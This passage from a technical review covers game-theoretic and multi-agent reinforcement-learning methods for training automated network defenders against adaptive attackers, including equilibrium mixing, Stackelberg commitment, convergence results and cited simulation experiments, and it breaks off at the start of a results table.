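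Small changes to the equilibrium attacker's probabilities also change what the defender learns. If the attacker picks A 30% of the time, the defender loses 0.7 on average by guarding A and 0.9 by guarding B, so training pushes it towards always guarding A. At 20%, the losses are 0.8 and 0.6, and training pushes it towards always guarding B. Many implementations of PPO add a small reward for randomness to keep the agent exploring. Against the equilibrium attacker, that reward would push the defender towards guarding each server half the time, which has an exploitability of 0.75.

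### Why a single-agent problem does not require randomness

If a POMDP has a best policy, it has one that never randomises. Let h be everything the defender has observed and done so far, and let Q(h, d) be the expected return from taking action d now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A policy that randomises at h can expect at most

Σ π(d | h) Q(h, d),

where the sum runs over the actions d. This is a weighted average, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Replacing the random choice with the action that has the largest Q therefore never lowers the return. In an episode of fixed length, one can make this replacement at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start.

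The result also applies to attackers. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) prove it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* for an attacker facing a fixed defender in a game whose state both can see. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who tampers with a trained agent's observations, actions or rewards. They show that when the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker has an optimal attack that involves no randomness.

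The deterministic policy may need to remember the whole history. A defender without memory can benefit from randomness even in a POMDP. For example, if it has to inspect two hosts but cannot remember which one it inspected last, a fixed rule will always send it to the same host, while choosing at random will eventually take it to both.

The averaging argument fails in a game because the attacker's choice depends on the defender's probabilities. Always guarding A has a worst-case loss of 1, and always guarding B has a worst-case loss of 3. The 3-to-1 mixture has a worst-case loss of 0.75, which is lower than both and so cannot be their average. Mixing helps because each fixed policy is vulnerable to a different attack, and the attacker has to pick one without knowing which server is unguarded.

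Randomness helps the defender only while the attacker cannot predict the draw. The attacker gains nothing from knowing that the defender guards server A three-quarters of the time, but if it learns which server the defender is guarding tonight, it attacks the other one.

### Gaining from a public commitment

The defender loses nothing by publishing its probabilities in a zero-sum game, and may gain by doing so in other games. Conitzer uses the following example, in which each cell lists the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

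| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender gets 1 point more from Up than from Down, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who expects Up plays Left, and the defender gets 1 point. (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the defender can commit to a policy and the attacker sees it before choosing. If the defender commits to Down, the attacker prefers Right, and the defender gets 2. The defender does better by committing to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. Left and Right are then each worth 0.5 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks this tie by playing Right, the defender gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 on average. An outcome of this kind, with one player committing and the other responding, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

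An independent learner will not find this policy. Up gives the defender a reward 1 higher than Down whether the attacker in training plays Left, Right or a mixture, so the learner settles on Up. Down is valuable only because it changes what the attacker does, and the defender's learning cannot change the policy of an attacker that is part of a fixed environment.

A promise to play Down is not enough, because the defender would want to break it once the attacker had chosen. The attacker must also know the probabilities but not the result of the coin toss. If it saw the result, it would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and the defender would average only 1.5. Defensive software that runs unchanged for months may approximate such a commitment reasonably well, because an intruder can probe it repeatedly and learn how often it takes each action.

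The tie is a weak point, because if the attacker breaks it the other way and plays Left, the defender gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. The usual answer is to move slightly away from the tie. If the defender plays Up 49% of the time, the attacker strictly prefers Right and the defender gets 2.49. This works against an attacker who notices small differences, but the attacker's payoff is only 0.02 higher for Right than for Left, so a slightly careless attacker might still choose Left and leave the defender with 0.49. Playing Up 40% of the time would lower the defender's payoff by another 0.09 but widen the attacker's preference for Right to 0.2, which seems worthwhile.

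Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that the problem is general. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which either involves no randomness and leaves the follower only one best reply, or is mixed and leaves the follower another best reply that hurts the leader. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

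The defender may also be unsure whether the attacker is watching, since surveillance takes time and some defences are hard to observe. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games this uncertainty does not matter, because the defender's best commitment is also one of its Nash equilibrium policies. They prove this for games in which a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The result fails if the attacker can attack several targets at once, and in their experiments the best commitment then differed from the Nash equilibrium policies in a relatively large number of games. Network intruders often can attack several machines at once, so a network defender cannot rely on this result.

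### Attackers of several types

Sengupta and Kambhampati extended the idea of commitment to games with many steps and several types of attacker. They applied it to moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The changes need to be unpredictable to work, but making them too often slows the service down.

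They call the model a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. It consists of

(P, S, Θ, A, τ, U, γ),

where P contains the defender and t types of attacker, and S is the set of states. Θ gives, for each state s, the probability θₛ(i) that the defender faces type i. Each player has its own actions in A and its own payoffs in U. The transition rule τ gives the probability of the next state for each combination of defender action, attacker type and attacker action, and γ is the discount factor. The defender commits to a policy x, and every type of attacker knows x and plays its own best response. The model therefore has uncertainty about who the attacker is, as a POMDP with several attacker types does, but each type's behaviour changes when the defender's policy changes.

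To learn the defender's policy, Sengupta and Kambhampati adapted Q-learning. At each step their program

1. draws an attacker type i from θₛ;
2. picks an action for the defender and one for that attacker, mostly from their current policies and occasionally at random;
3. runs both actions in a simulator, which returns a reward for each side and the next state;
4. updates two estimates, the defender's Q for facing type i and type i's own Q, each of which depends on both sides' actions;
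5. treats the Q values in that state as the payoff table of a one-step game and solves it for the defender's best commitment and each type's best reply.

The last step replaces the maximum over the agent's own actions in ordinary Q-learning. Solving such a one-step game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but in practice a standard solver took less than a second with more than 300 possible attacks. Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that the procedure converges to the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

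They tested it on a simulated web application with four configurations, made by combining Python or PHP with one of two databases. The attackers were a database specialist with 269 possible attacks, an unskilled "script kiddie" with 34 and a mainstream hacker with 48. All of them responded to the defender's policy. Over six runs, the new method beat uniformly random switching in all four states, and it beat a rival learning method in two and tied with it in the others. The rival weighted its rewards by the probability of each attacker type but did not account for the attackers' responses. In one state, it repeatedly switched to a promising configuration, then left when the attackers changed their attack and the reward fell. Random switching did better than the rival in that state because it favoured no configuration that attackers could exploit.

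The result supports the case against independent learning, but under favourable conditions. The defender saw the true state, knew how likely each type was, and had a simulator that returned the attackers' rewards. A defender of a real network has none of these. Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants*, applied Stackelberg Q-learning to a reactor's feedwater control system under similar assumptions, which they describe as unrealistic. They also considered only commitments to a single action and left mixed commitments for later work. This restriction would raise the defender's loss from 0.75 to 1 in the two-server game and lower the payoff from 2.5 to 2 in Conitzer's example.

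### Teams need shared randomness

A team of defenders may have to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two defenders protect two equally valuable servers, and they stop an attack only if both are at the server under attack. If one coin toss decides where both go, they stop half of all attacks, whichever server the attacker chooses. If each tosses a separate coin, they are at different servers half the time and stop only a quarter of attacks.

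Biasing the separate coins does not help. If the defenders go to the first server with probabilities x and y, they stop a fraction xy of attacks there and (1 − x)(1 − y) at the second. The product of these two fractions is at most 1/16, because x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4. At least one of the fractions is therefore no more than 1/4, and the attacker can choose that server.

Von Neumann's theorem also fails for this team. If the defenders randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is to stop a quarter of attacks on average. But if they know the attacker's mixed strategy, they can always stop at least half by both going to the server it attacks more often. The gap exists because the defenders cannot coordinate their random choices. A shared random seed closes it, as long as the attacker does not know the seed.

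Separate learners have no obvious way to discover this. If the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose a server, two defenders who always go to the first server stop half of all attacks, the most any team could stop, but they stop none once the attacker notices. In CAGE 4, where five defenders each choose actions from their own observations, a policy that randomises separately inside each network has the same limitation.

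### Is equilibrium play too cautious?

Real attackers make mistakes, and an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit them. Against an attacker who always attacks A, the equilibrium defender of the two-server game leaves A open a quarter of the time and loses 0.75 on average. A defender who had noticed the pattern would always guard A and lose nothing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call equilibrium play "overly conservative" against opponents of limited rationality. This criticism is especially strong in the two-server game, where the equilibrium defender loses an average of 0.75 to every attacker, however foolish. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that in any symmetric zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, the equilibrium player likewise gets the same average result against every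 opponent, which is zero.

A best response can do badly when the model of the opponent is wrong. Johanson and colleagues measured this with programs that play two-player Texas Hold'em. They built a statistical model of each of seven opponents from observed play, usually 5 million hands, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They then played each response against all seven opponents and against CFR5, a program that was close to equilibrium. The table shows the policies aimed at A60, a weak program, along with CFR5. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

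| Policy | Against A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium (CFR5) | 93 | 0 (against itself) | 56 |

The best response won 23 times as much against A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but lost to every other opponent. The middle row shows Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response. Computing it means solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability c and can otherwise play any strategy. The solution is an equilibrium policy when c = 0 and a best response to the model when c = 1.

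The two-server game shows how this takes into account the damage a mistake would do. Suppose the model is "always attack A". If c is below 1/4, the free part of the attacker's play can still bring the overall rate of attacks on A down to 1/4, and the defender keeps to its equilibrium policy. If c is above 1/4, the rate stays above 1/4 and the defender always guards A. If the model is "always attack B", the defender does not switch to always guarding B until c is above 3/4. It needs much more confidence in the model to do this because it would lose 3 if the attacker chose A.

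Johanson and colleagues also prove that a restricted Nash response is the best reply to the model among all policies that are no more exploitable than it is. A defender can therefore choose how much exploitability to accept and use the best reply within that limit. In the two-server game, a defender that accepts an exploitability of 0.1 can guard A 85% of the time. Its expected loss against "always attack A" then falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and its expected loss against any attacker is at most 0.85. The same limit helps little against "always attack B", because the defender can reduce its guard on A only to about 72%, which lowers its expected loss by about 0.03.

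In the poker experiments, the trade was usually worthwhile because the first small departures from equilibrium produced much of the available gain. A player that chose among four restricted responses during play beat two unfamiliar programs by more than the near-equilibrium player did, while a player that chose among four best responses did badly against them.

### Exploiting mistakes safely

A stricter version of the idea allows no budget. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from a weak opponent while still guaranteeing at least the game value in expectation. In some games this is possible because the opponent makes mistakes that lower its payoff even against an equilibrium policy, and the player can risk what it has gained from them. In the two-server game no such mistakes exist,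 so the defender cannot safely depart from 3/4. The first time it does, some attack has an expected cost above 0.75, and the attacker can keep the defender's expected cost at 0.75 or more from then on.

Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a small total loss that does not grow with the length of the game. Their algorithm plays a mixture of the equilibrium policy and a learning algorithm that adapts to the opponent. At first, nearly all the weight is on the equilibrium policy. Whenever it appears from past rounds that some other policy would have done much better, the algorithm restarts the learner and doubles its weight. In the two-server game, their theorem limits the defender's total expected loss, over any number of rounds, to 3 points more than the equilibrium policy would have lost. Against an attacker who always picks A, the defender's average loss per round falls towards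 zero, but this may take a long time because the total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy can grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to an explicit exploitability budget, which their agent checks before every change of policy. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval that remains valid under repeated checking lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency. It then builds a cautious model from the confirmed weaknesses and computes restricted responses for several values of c. Before playing a response, it calculates that response's exact exploitability and rejects the response if its exploitability exceeds the budget. A mistaken model can therefore reduce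 the agent's profit but cannot push its exploitability over the budget.

Li and Huang tested the agent on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, and on two other small games. Against one opponent with many slight weaknesses, a response with c = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. A simpler agent, which used the same model but chose at random between the equilibrium policy and the full best response, exceeded the Leduc budget almost fourteenfold. They found no violation of the guarantee in 36,000 hands against opponents designed to break it.

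This check requires an exact best response, which researchers can compute for a six-card poker game but not for a network simulator. In a simulator, they have to train an attacker, which may miss the worst weakness. In large games the equilibrium is also only approximate, so Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, compare an adapted policy with the exploitable policy it started from rather than with an exact equilibrium.

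### When the attacker has other aims

An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game limits the defender's expected loss even against an imperfect attacker. The defender who guards A three-quarters of the time has an expected loss of at most 0.75, however the attacker plays. This guarantee no longer holds when the attacker's gains are not the defender's losses.

Suppose the attacker wants any server it can get, perhaps to send spam, and gains 1 point from either. The defender still loses 3 for A and 1 for B. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender now guards A only half the time, because that makes this attacker indifferent between the two servers. The attacker still picks A a quarter of the time, and the defender still loses 0.75 on average. But if the attacker moves all its attacks to A, its own average gain stays at 0.5 while the defender's average loss doubles to 1.5. This equilibrium has zero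 exploitability under Lanier and colleagues' formula, which they apply to general-sum games. The formula measures how much each side can gain by switching strategy, which in such a game does not limit how much the defender can lose when the attacker switches.

The defender has two better options, depending on what it knows. It can ignore the attacker's aims and go on guarding A three-quarters of the time, which still limits its loss to 0.75. Or it can publicly commit to guarding A 51% of the time. The spammer then prefers B, and the defender loses only 0.51. But if the attacker actually wants the data on A, the defender loses 1.47 under this commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues give a similar example with three targets that the attacker values equally but the defender does not. Covering each target a third of the time limits the attacker's payoff the most, while the policy that minimises the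 defender's own worst-case loss covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

They note that none of the security games in use at the time was zero-sum. An attacker also cares about the cost of an attack and its propaganda value, which may not matter to the defender. To choose a good strategy to commit to, a defender has to estimate these preferences, whereas it can compute the worst-case policy from its own losses alone. Making a simulator zero-sum is therefore a cautious choice. If training reaches the equilibrium, the defender's guarantee holds whatever the attacker's aims, provided the simulator includes every action the attacker can take.

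## Why the environment changes when both sides learn

A zero-sum simulator protects the defender only if training gets close to the equilibrium. Training often does not get that close when the attacker and defender learn independently at the same time, because each side's progress changes the problem the other is trying to solve.

In the defender's POMDP, the transitions P̄ and rewards R̄ are averages over the attacker's policy. Let σₖ be that policy after the attacker's k-th update, and let P̄ₖ and R̄ₖ be the resulting transitions and rewards. The rules of the simulated network stay the same throughout training, but P̄ₖ and R̄ₖ change whenever σₖ does, so every attacker update gives the defender a new POMDP. The defender's environment is therefore non-stationary, meaning that its transitions and rewards change over time. The attacker's environment is also non-stationary because it depends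 on the defender's changing policy.

A small change in the attacker's policy changes the defender's POMDP only slightly, because the total change in the next-state probabilities is at most the total change in the attacker's action probabilities. The defender's best policy can still change completely, as it does in the two-server game when the attacker's rate of attacks on A crosses 1/4.

### What single-agent learning assumes

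The theory behind Q-learning assumes a stationary environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such an environment cannot contain other agents that adapt. In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step size, α, shrinks slowly enough. Random errors then average out as the estimates approach a fixed target. When the attacker also learns, the correct values of the defender's actions change with every attacker update, so the estimates have no fixed target to approach.

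A shrinking step size can even do harm. Suppose the attacker attacks A for 1,000 rounds and then switches permanently to B. If the defender estimates the attack rate on A by averaging all past rounds, its step size shrinks over time, and it needs another 3,000 rounds before the estimate falls to 1/4 and it has a reason to guard B. With a constant α of 0.1, it needs only 14. But a constant step size also makes the estimate jump with every attack, so the defender never settles against an attacker that randomises.

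Stored experience goes out of date as well. Deep Q-networks usually keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If a buffer holds 1,000 rounds, and the attacker chose A in 90% of the older half and 10% of the newer half, the overall rate is 50% and the defender learns to guard A. Against the current attacker, guarding A loses 0.9 points a round, while guarding B would lose 0.3.

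PPO suffers less from this because it discards each batch after a few updates. Its ratio ρ also accounts for changes in the learner's own policy since it collected the batch, but not for changes in the attacker's policy. An independent learner cannot correct for those because it does not see the attacker's action probabilities. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) describes the problem as distribution shift, in which the data stop matching the assumptions of single-agent algorithms when agents update independently.

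### Drift that does not respond to the learner

Networks also change for reasons unrelated to the contest. Hammar and Stadler mention that security teams face continual infrastructure upgrades and increasingly sophisticated attacks. Both make a defender's environment non-stationary, but only an attacker can change in response to the defender.

When a company replaces its servers, the change does not depend on the policy the defender has learned. The defender can adapt by giving more weight to recent data or retraining regularly. In the two-server game, if the attack rate drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the defender's behaviour, a defender that always plays its best response to the recent rate does nearly as well as possible. But if the attacker is watching the defender, it can exploit this pattern.

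One way to distinguish drift from changes that respond to the defender is to stop updating the defender in a simulator. Drift continues, but the responses to the defender stop once the attacker has finished adapting. By this test, an attacker who improves by practising on other companies causes drift, even though the attacker is learning.

### Two learners in the two-server game

Suppose the two sides take turns training, each until it finds a best response. Training then cycles through guard A, attack B, guard B, attack A. If the sides play one round after each change, the defender loses 1, 0, 3 and 0 points in every cycle. Its average loss is 1 point per round, compared with 0.75 at the equilibrium.

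The defender's loss falls to zero each time it trains, so every stage of this training looks successful. The final defender's quality depends on when the researcher stops, because always guarding B is far more exploitable than always guarding A.

Smaller updates do not solve the problem. Let the defender guard A with probability 3/4 + x and the attacker attack A with probability 1/4 + y, so that x and y are the distances from equilibrium. The expected loss is

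(3/4 + x)(3/4 − y) + 3(1/4 − x)(1/4 + y) = 0.75 − 4xy.

The slope of the loss is −4y in the x direction and −4x in the y direction. The defender takes a step of size η down its slope, and the attacker simultaneously takes one up its own:

x′ = x + 4ηy,

y′ = y − 4ηx.

When we square and add these, the terms in xy cancel, leaving

x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore moves the pair further from equilibrium in an outward spiral. With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% a step and each circuit takes about 32 steps. If the attacker starts at its equilibrium policy and the defender guards A 80% of the time instead of 75%, the defender reaches 100% at step 93. The spiral then stops growing because probabilities must stay between 0 and 100%, but play keeps circling, and the defender's probability of guarding A swings between about 46% and 100%. At the low end, the defender's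 exploitability is nearly 0.9, which is worse than if it chose by tossing a fair coin.

Reducing η slows the spiral without reversing it. The distance from equilibrium grows by about 87% per circuit with η = 0.05 and by 6.5% with η = 0.005. If the sides alternate their gradient steps, play stays on a closed loop around the equilibrium but does not approach it. The average policy over a circuit is much closer to the equilibrium than most of the individual policies, which is one reason methods such as fictitious play use averages.

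### What theory rules out

These cycles come from one particular learning rule, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a more general limit. They call a learning process uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. A player may still use its own payoffs and see the others' current policies. Independent learners see less than this, so they are also uncoupled. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, no uncoupled process is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic processes in which adjustments depend on current policies but not past ones.

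One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a circle, each of whom has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action 50% of the time. After a slight change to player 3's payoffs, player 1 chooses its first action 51% of the time in equilibrium, while the other two stay at 50%. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule it responds to the same play in the same way in both. To converge in the altered game, player 1 has to stay at 51% when it gets there. It then also stays at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%.

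The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them tends to return to equilibrium on its own. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, which stability would require.

The theorem does not rule out convergence in narrower families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games as an exception because each player's payoffs determine the other's. The obstacle therefore remains for a network simulator that gives the attacker and defender separate aims, but not for a zero-sum one. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that players who experiment randomly and remember the last two rounds can find a non-random equilibrium if one exists, but the two-server game has none.

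### What theory guarantees for zero-sum games

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that independent policy-gradient learners can approach equilibrium in a zero-sum stochastic game if one learns much more slowly than the other. The fast learner stays close to a best response to the slow learner's current policy, so the slow learner moves towards the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

In the two-server game, suppose the attacker keeps a step size of 0.05 and the defender's falls to 0.0005. The defender then settles within 0.03 of its equilibrium probability, and its exploitability stays below 0.08, while the attacker keeps swinging between never attacking A and attacking it about half the time. The theorem likewise covers only the slower player. It guarantees that this player's policies are good on average over training, but not that the final policy is good.

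The rates in the theorem are also impractically small. To bring the average error down to ε, the slow rate must scale with ε^10.5 and the fast one with ε^6. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow learner's steps are about 30,000 times smaller than the fast learner's. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to find the best possible figures. In a simulator, the researcher can set both rates and make the defender the slow learner, but cannot set the learning rate of a real attacker.

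Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the need for that agreement. Both players follow the same rule, and neither has to see the other's actions or know that an opponent exists. Each player estimates how good its actions are and, more slowly, updates a separate estimate of each state's long-run value. Because the long-run estimates hardly change, the players learn in each state almost as if they were repeating a one-step game. The value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and suitably weighted averages of the policies converge to equilibrium policies. A player using this rule against a fixed opponent learns a best response.

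This result requires play to keep returning to every state. If an intruder permanently disables a server, the players can learn nothing more about the states in which it worked. A simulator can avoid this by resetting the network. Sayin and colleagues confirmed the convergence in simulations of a game with five states and three actions per player, far smaller than CAGE 2.

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a bound on how much experience such learners need. The number of samples grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. A further error remains because the players always randomise slightly. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends this kind of analysis from tables to function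 approximation and relates its learning rule to the deep Q-network.

All these guarantees assume that both players see the full state, which neither side of a network intrusion does. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) proved convergence for independent learners that see only their own observations. Each player acts only on recent observations and actions, which works if older information quickly becomes irrelevant. Earlier methods with guarantees for partially observable games needed a central controller or shared information.

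But the proof does not cover network defence, for two reasons. It requires that each player's actions affect only that player's own part of the state, whereas an attacker changes the state of the defender's machines. It also requires a potential game, in which a single function rises whenever any player improves its own result. The two-server game cannot have such a function, because the function would have to rise at each of the four steps in the cycle of best responses and yet return to its starting value.

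*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) still gives zero-sum and potential games as its examples of classes with convergence guarantees. A theorem for independent learners in a partially observable attacker-defender game would have to go beyond these results. Without one, researchers have to test experimentally whether such training works.

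### Experiments with two learners

Littman compared independent Q-learning with minimax-Q on a simplified two-player football game, played on a 4-by-5 grid. Minimax-Q is a version of Q-learning that records both players' actions and chooses the policy with the best worst case in each state. Littman trained each method for a million steps against either a random player or a copy of itself, then trained a new Q-learning opponent, the challenger, to beat each finished policy. The table shows the percentage of games that each policy won.

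| Training | Against a random player | Against a hand-written player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q against itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning against itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

Training two Q-learners against each other produced the policy that did best against both the random and the hand-written player, but that policy never beat its challenger. Littman attributes the good result against the hand-written player to luck, and the failure against the challenger largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies. In this game, every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Training against a learning opponent did not make the policy robust, and the tests against the random and hand-written players did not reveal this weakness.

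Other learning rules can behave differently in the same contest. *Distributed Strategic Learning with Application to Network Security* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2011) simulates an administrator who chooses high or low protection and an intruder who chooses a strong or weak attack. At equilibrium, the administrator chooses high protection half the time and the intruder makes a strong attack a third of the time. With a rule that directly reinforces successful actions, neither side's policy settled, although the averages over time approached the equilibrium.

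A softmax rule gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated payoffs. With this rule, the policies themselves converged, but to a point slightly off the equilibrium. At that point, the administrator chose high protection 52.8% of the time. The constant randomness pulls each policy back towards an even mixture, which damps the cycle but adds a small bias. Regularised policy-gradient methods use the same idea.

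*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in a Cyber Security Simulation* (Elderman, Pater and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network. The attacker has to pass through one of two intermediate servers to reach a data server, using any of ten types of attack. The defender can strengthen a server against one type or improve its ability to detect failed attacks. Elderman and colleagues tested several learning methods for each side and ran every pairing ten times for 20,000 games. A score of 1 means the defender won every game, and −1 means the attacker did.

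When both sides used the same simple method, which usually picks the action with the best record and occasionally a random one, the defender's average score was −0.15. The score fluctuated heavily, and neither side could keep an advantage. Defenders with neural networks did particularly badly. Against the four attackers that learned from whole-game results, a network with one hidden layer scored between −0.32 and −0.43, while the best simple defender, which used softmax, scored between −0.07 and −0.10. Against an attacker that chose at random and did not learn, all the defenders scored about 0.9.

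Elderman and colleagues conclude that neural networks adapt too slowly to a changing opponent. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of using a neural network. The simple defenders ignored the state of the computer network and learned only one value for each action, so they had much less to relearn when the attacker changed. The neural network was also very small, with six hidden units.

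Discounted UCB, an exploration method designed for changing environments, gives more weight to recent results. For the defender, it did worse than ordinary UCB, with an average score of −0.07 against 0.10, which surprised Elderman and colleagues. This may be because the method is better suited to drift than to an opponent that responds.

### Fixed and learning opponents compared

Hammar and Stadler trained the same algorithm on the same four-node network against both fixed and learning opponents, which allows a more direct comparison. In each round, the attacker either scans a server or strengthens one of four types of attack on it. The attacker compromises the server when the attack's strength exceeds the matching defence. If an attack fails, the defender detects it with a probability that depends on the server's detection level, and detection ends the game. The defender raises one defence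 or one detection level each turn. The winner receives 1 point and the loser −1.

Each training run had 10,000 iterations, with 2,000 rounds of play in each, and was repeated with five random seeds. The modified version of PPO chooses a server first and then what to do there, so it has fewer options to consider at once. Against the fixed opponents, training converged in all three scenarios, and the modified PPO beat both ordinary PPO and an older policy-gradient method.

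When both sides learned, the training program used an opponent pool to stabilise training. It saved copies of both policies every 50 iterations and drew opponents from these copies half the time, so that neither side would adapt only to the other's latest policy. The three scenarios differ in the network's initial defences, but detection starts out weak in all of them.

| Scenario | Initial defences | Result when both sides learned |
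|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, with one weak spot on each server | Settled after about 1,000 iterations |
| 2 | Strong, with a weak spot on only one of the two intermediate servers | Settled after about 1,000 iterations |
| 3 | Weak everywhere | Oscillated with growing amplitude |

Hammar and Stadler describe the policies that settled as "fully stochastic", meaning that they gave several actions a substantial probability in the same situation. The theory predicts this contrast with the mostly deterministic policies that the same algorithm learned against fixed opponents.

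Hammar and Stadler interpret the oscillation in scenario 3 as a sign that each side was overfitting to the other's latest policy, despite the pool. All the servers in that scenario are equally vulnerable, so the attacker can always switch to whichever route the defender neglects. This resembles the two-server game, but they did not test whether the same mechanism caused the oscillation.

The results for scenarios 1 and 2 are encouraging but incomplete. Hammar and Stadler measured how often the attacker won against the defender it was training with, and did not train new attackers against the finished defenders. A steady win rate shows that neither policy is improving against the other, but a new attacker might still find a weakness in the defender, as Littman's challengers did.

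### An attacker that knows how the defender learns

An attacker that understands the defender's learning algorithm can also choose its attacks to influence what the defender learns. Suppose the defender in the two-server game always guards the server that was attacked last. An attacker that knows this can alternate between the servers. The defender then always guards the wrong server and loses 3 points and 1 point in turn, an average of 2.

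*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attacker in a larger game. The network has three assets, each compromised or secure, and the loss of one can make the others easier to attack. The defender uses independent Q-learning and chooses actions by softmax. The attacker knows the game and the learning rule, and sees every action and reward, so it can calculate the defender's Q values at every step.

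The environment is stationary for this attacker. The defender's learning rule never changes, so Arslantas and colleagues obtain an ordinary MDP by adding the defender's Q values to the network state. The Q values can take infinitely many combinations, which rules out an exact solution, so they trained a neural network to estimate the value of each combined state, using 5 million samples in each of 50 rounds. They then ran the attacker against the learning defender in 50 trials of 2,000 episodes.

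The omniscient attacker consistently earned more reward than an attacker that used independent Q-learning. It also outperformed an attacker that knew the defender's Q values but maximised only its immediate reward, so part of its advantage came from planning ahead. Attackers with a larger neural network exploited the defender more successfully than those with a smaller one.

Making the defender choose more randomly narrowed the gap between the omniscient attacker and the ordinary one, because knowing the Q values was less useful for predicting the defender's actions. But the omniscient attacker's total reward rose, presumably because the defender made poor choices more often. Random choices protect the defender only if they are weighted towards the right actions, as they are at an equilibrium.

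Few real attackers could know this much, because they would need the defender's exact algorithm and settings as well as a record of everything it had done and experienced. The study is best read as a worst case for a defender that keeps learning after deployment. The owner can remove this weakness by freezing the policy after training, but an attacker then has a stationary target and can take as long as it needs to find a best response.

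## How defenders trained on one attacker fare against another

Researchers usually test a learned defender against the same attacker it trained with, so its score does not measure how well it would do against a different one. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked for 11 common flaws in 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. One flaw was ignoring how the environment would change in practice. Twenty-three papers (34.9%) did nothing about such changes and 13 (19.7%) dealt with only some of them. The other 30 either handled them or studied tasks in which they do not arise. The most common omission was the behaviour of other actors, as when a network defender trains against a fixed attacker.

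These percentages describe security research in general. Only 7 of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, while 15 are about intrusion detection and 15 about inputs that fool detectors. The review also left out multi-agent reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how many researchers train both sides.

### Two scripted attackers

McFadden and colleagues then changed the attacker between training and testing in MiniCAGE, the fast reimplementation of CAGE 2. They trained defenders against B-line, which heads straight for the operational server, against Meander, which takes over each subnet in turn, and against a mixture of the two. The table gives the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A perfect score is zero.

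| Trained on | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
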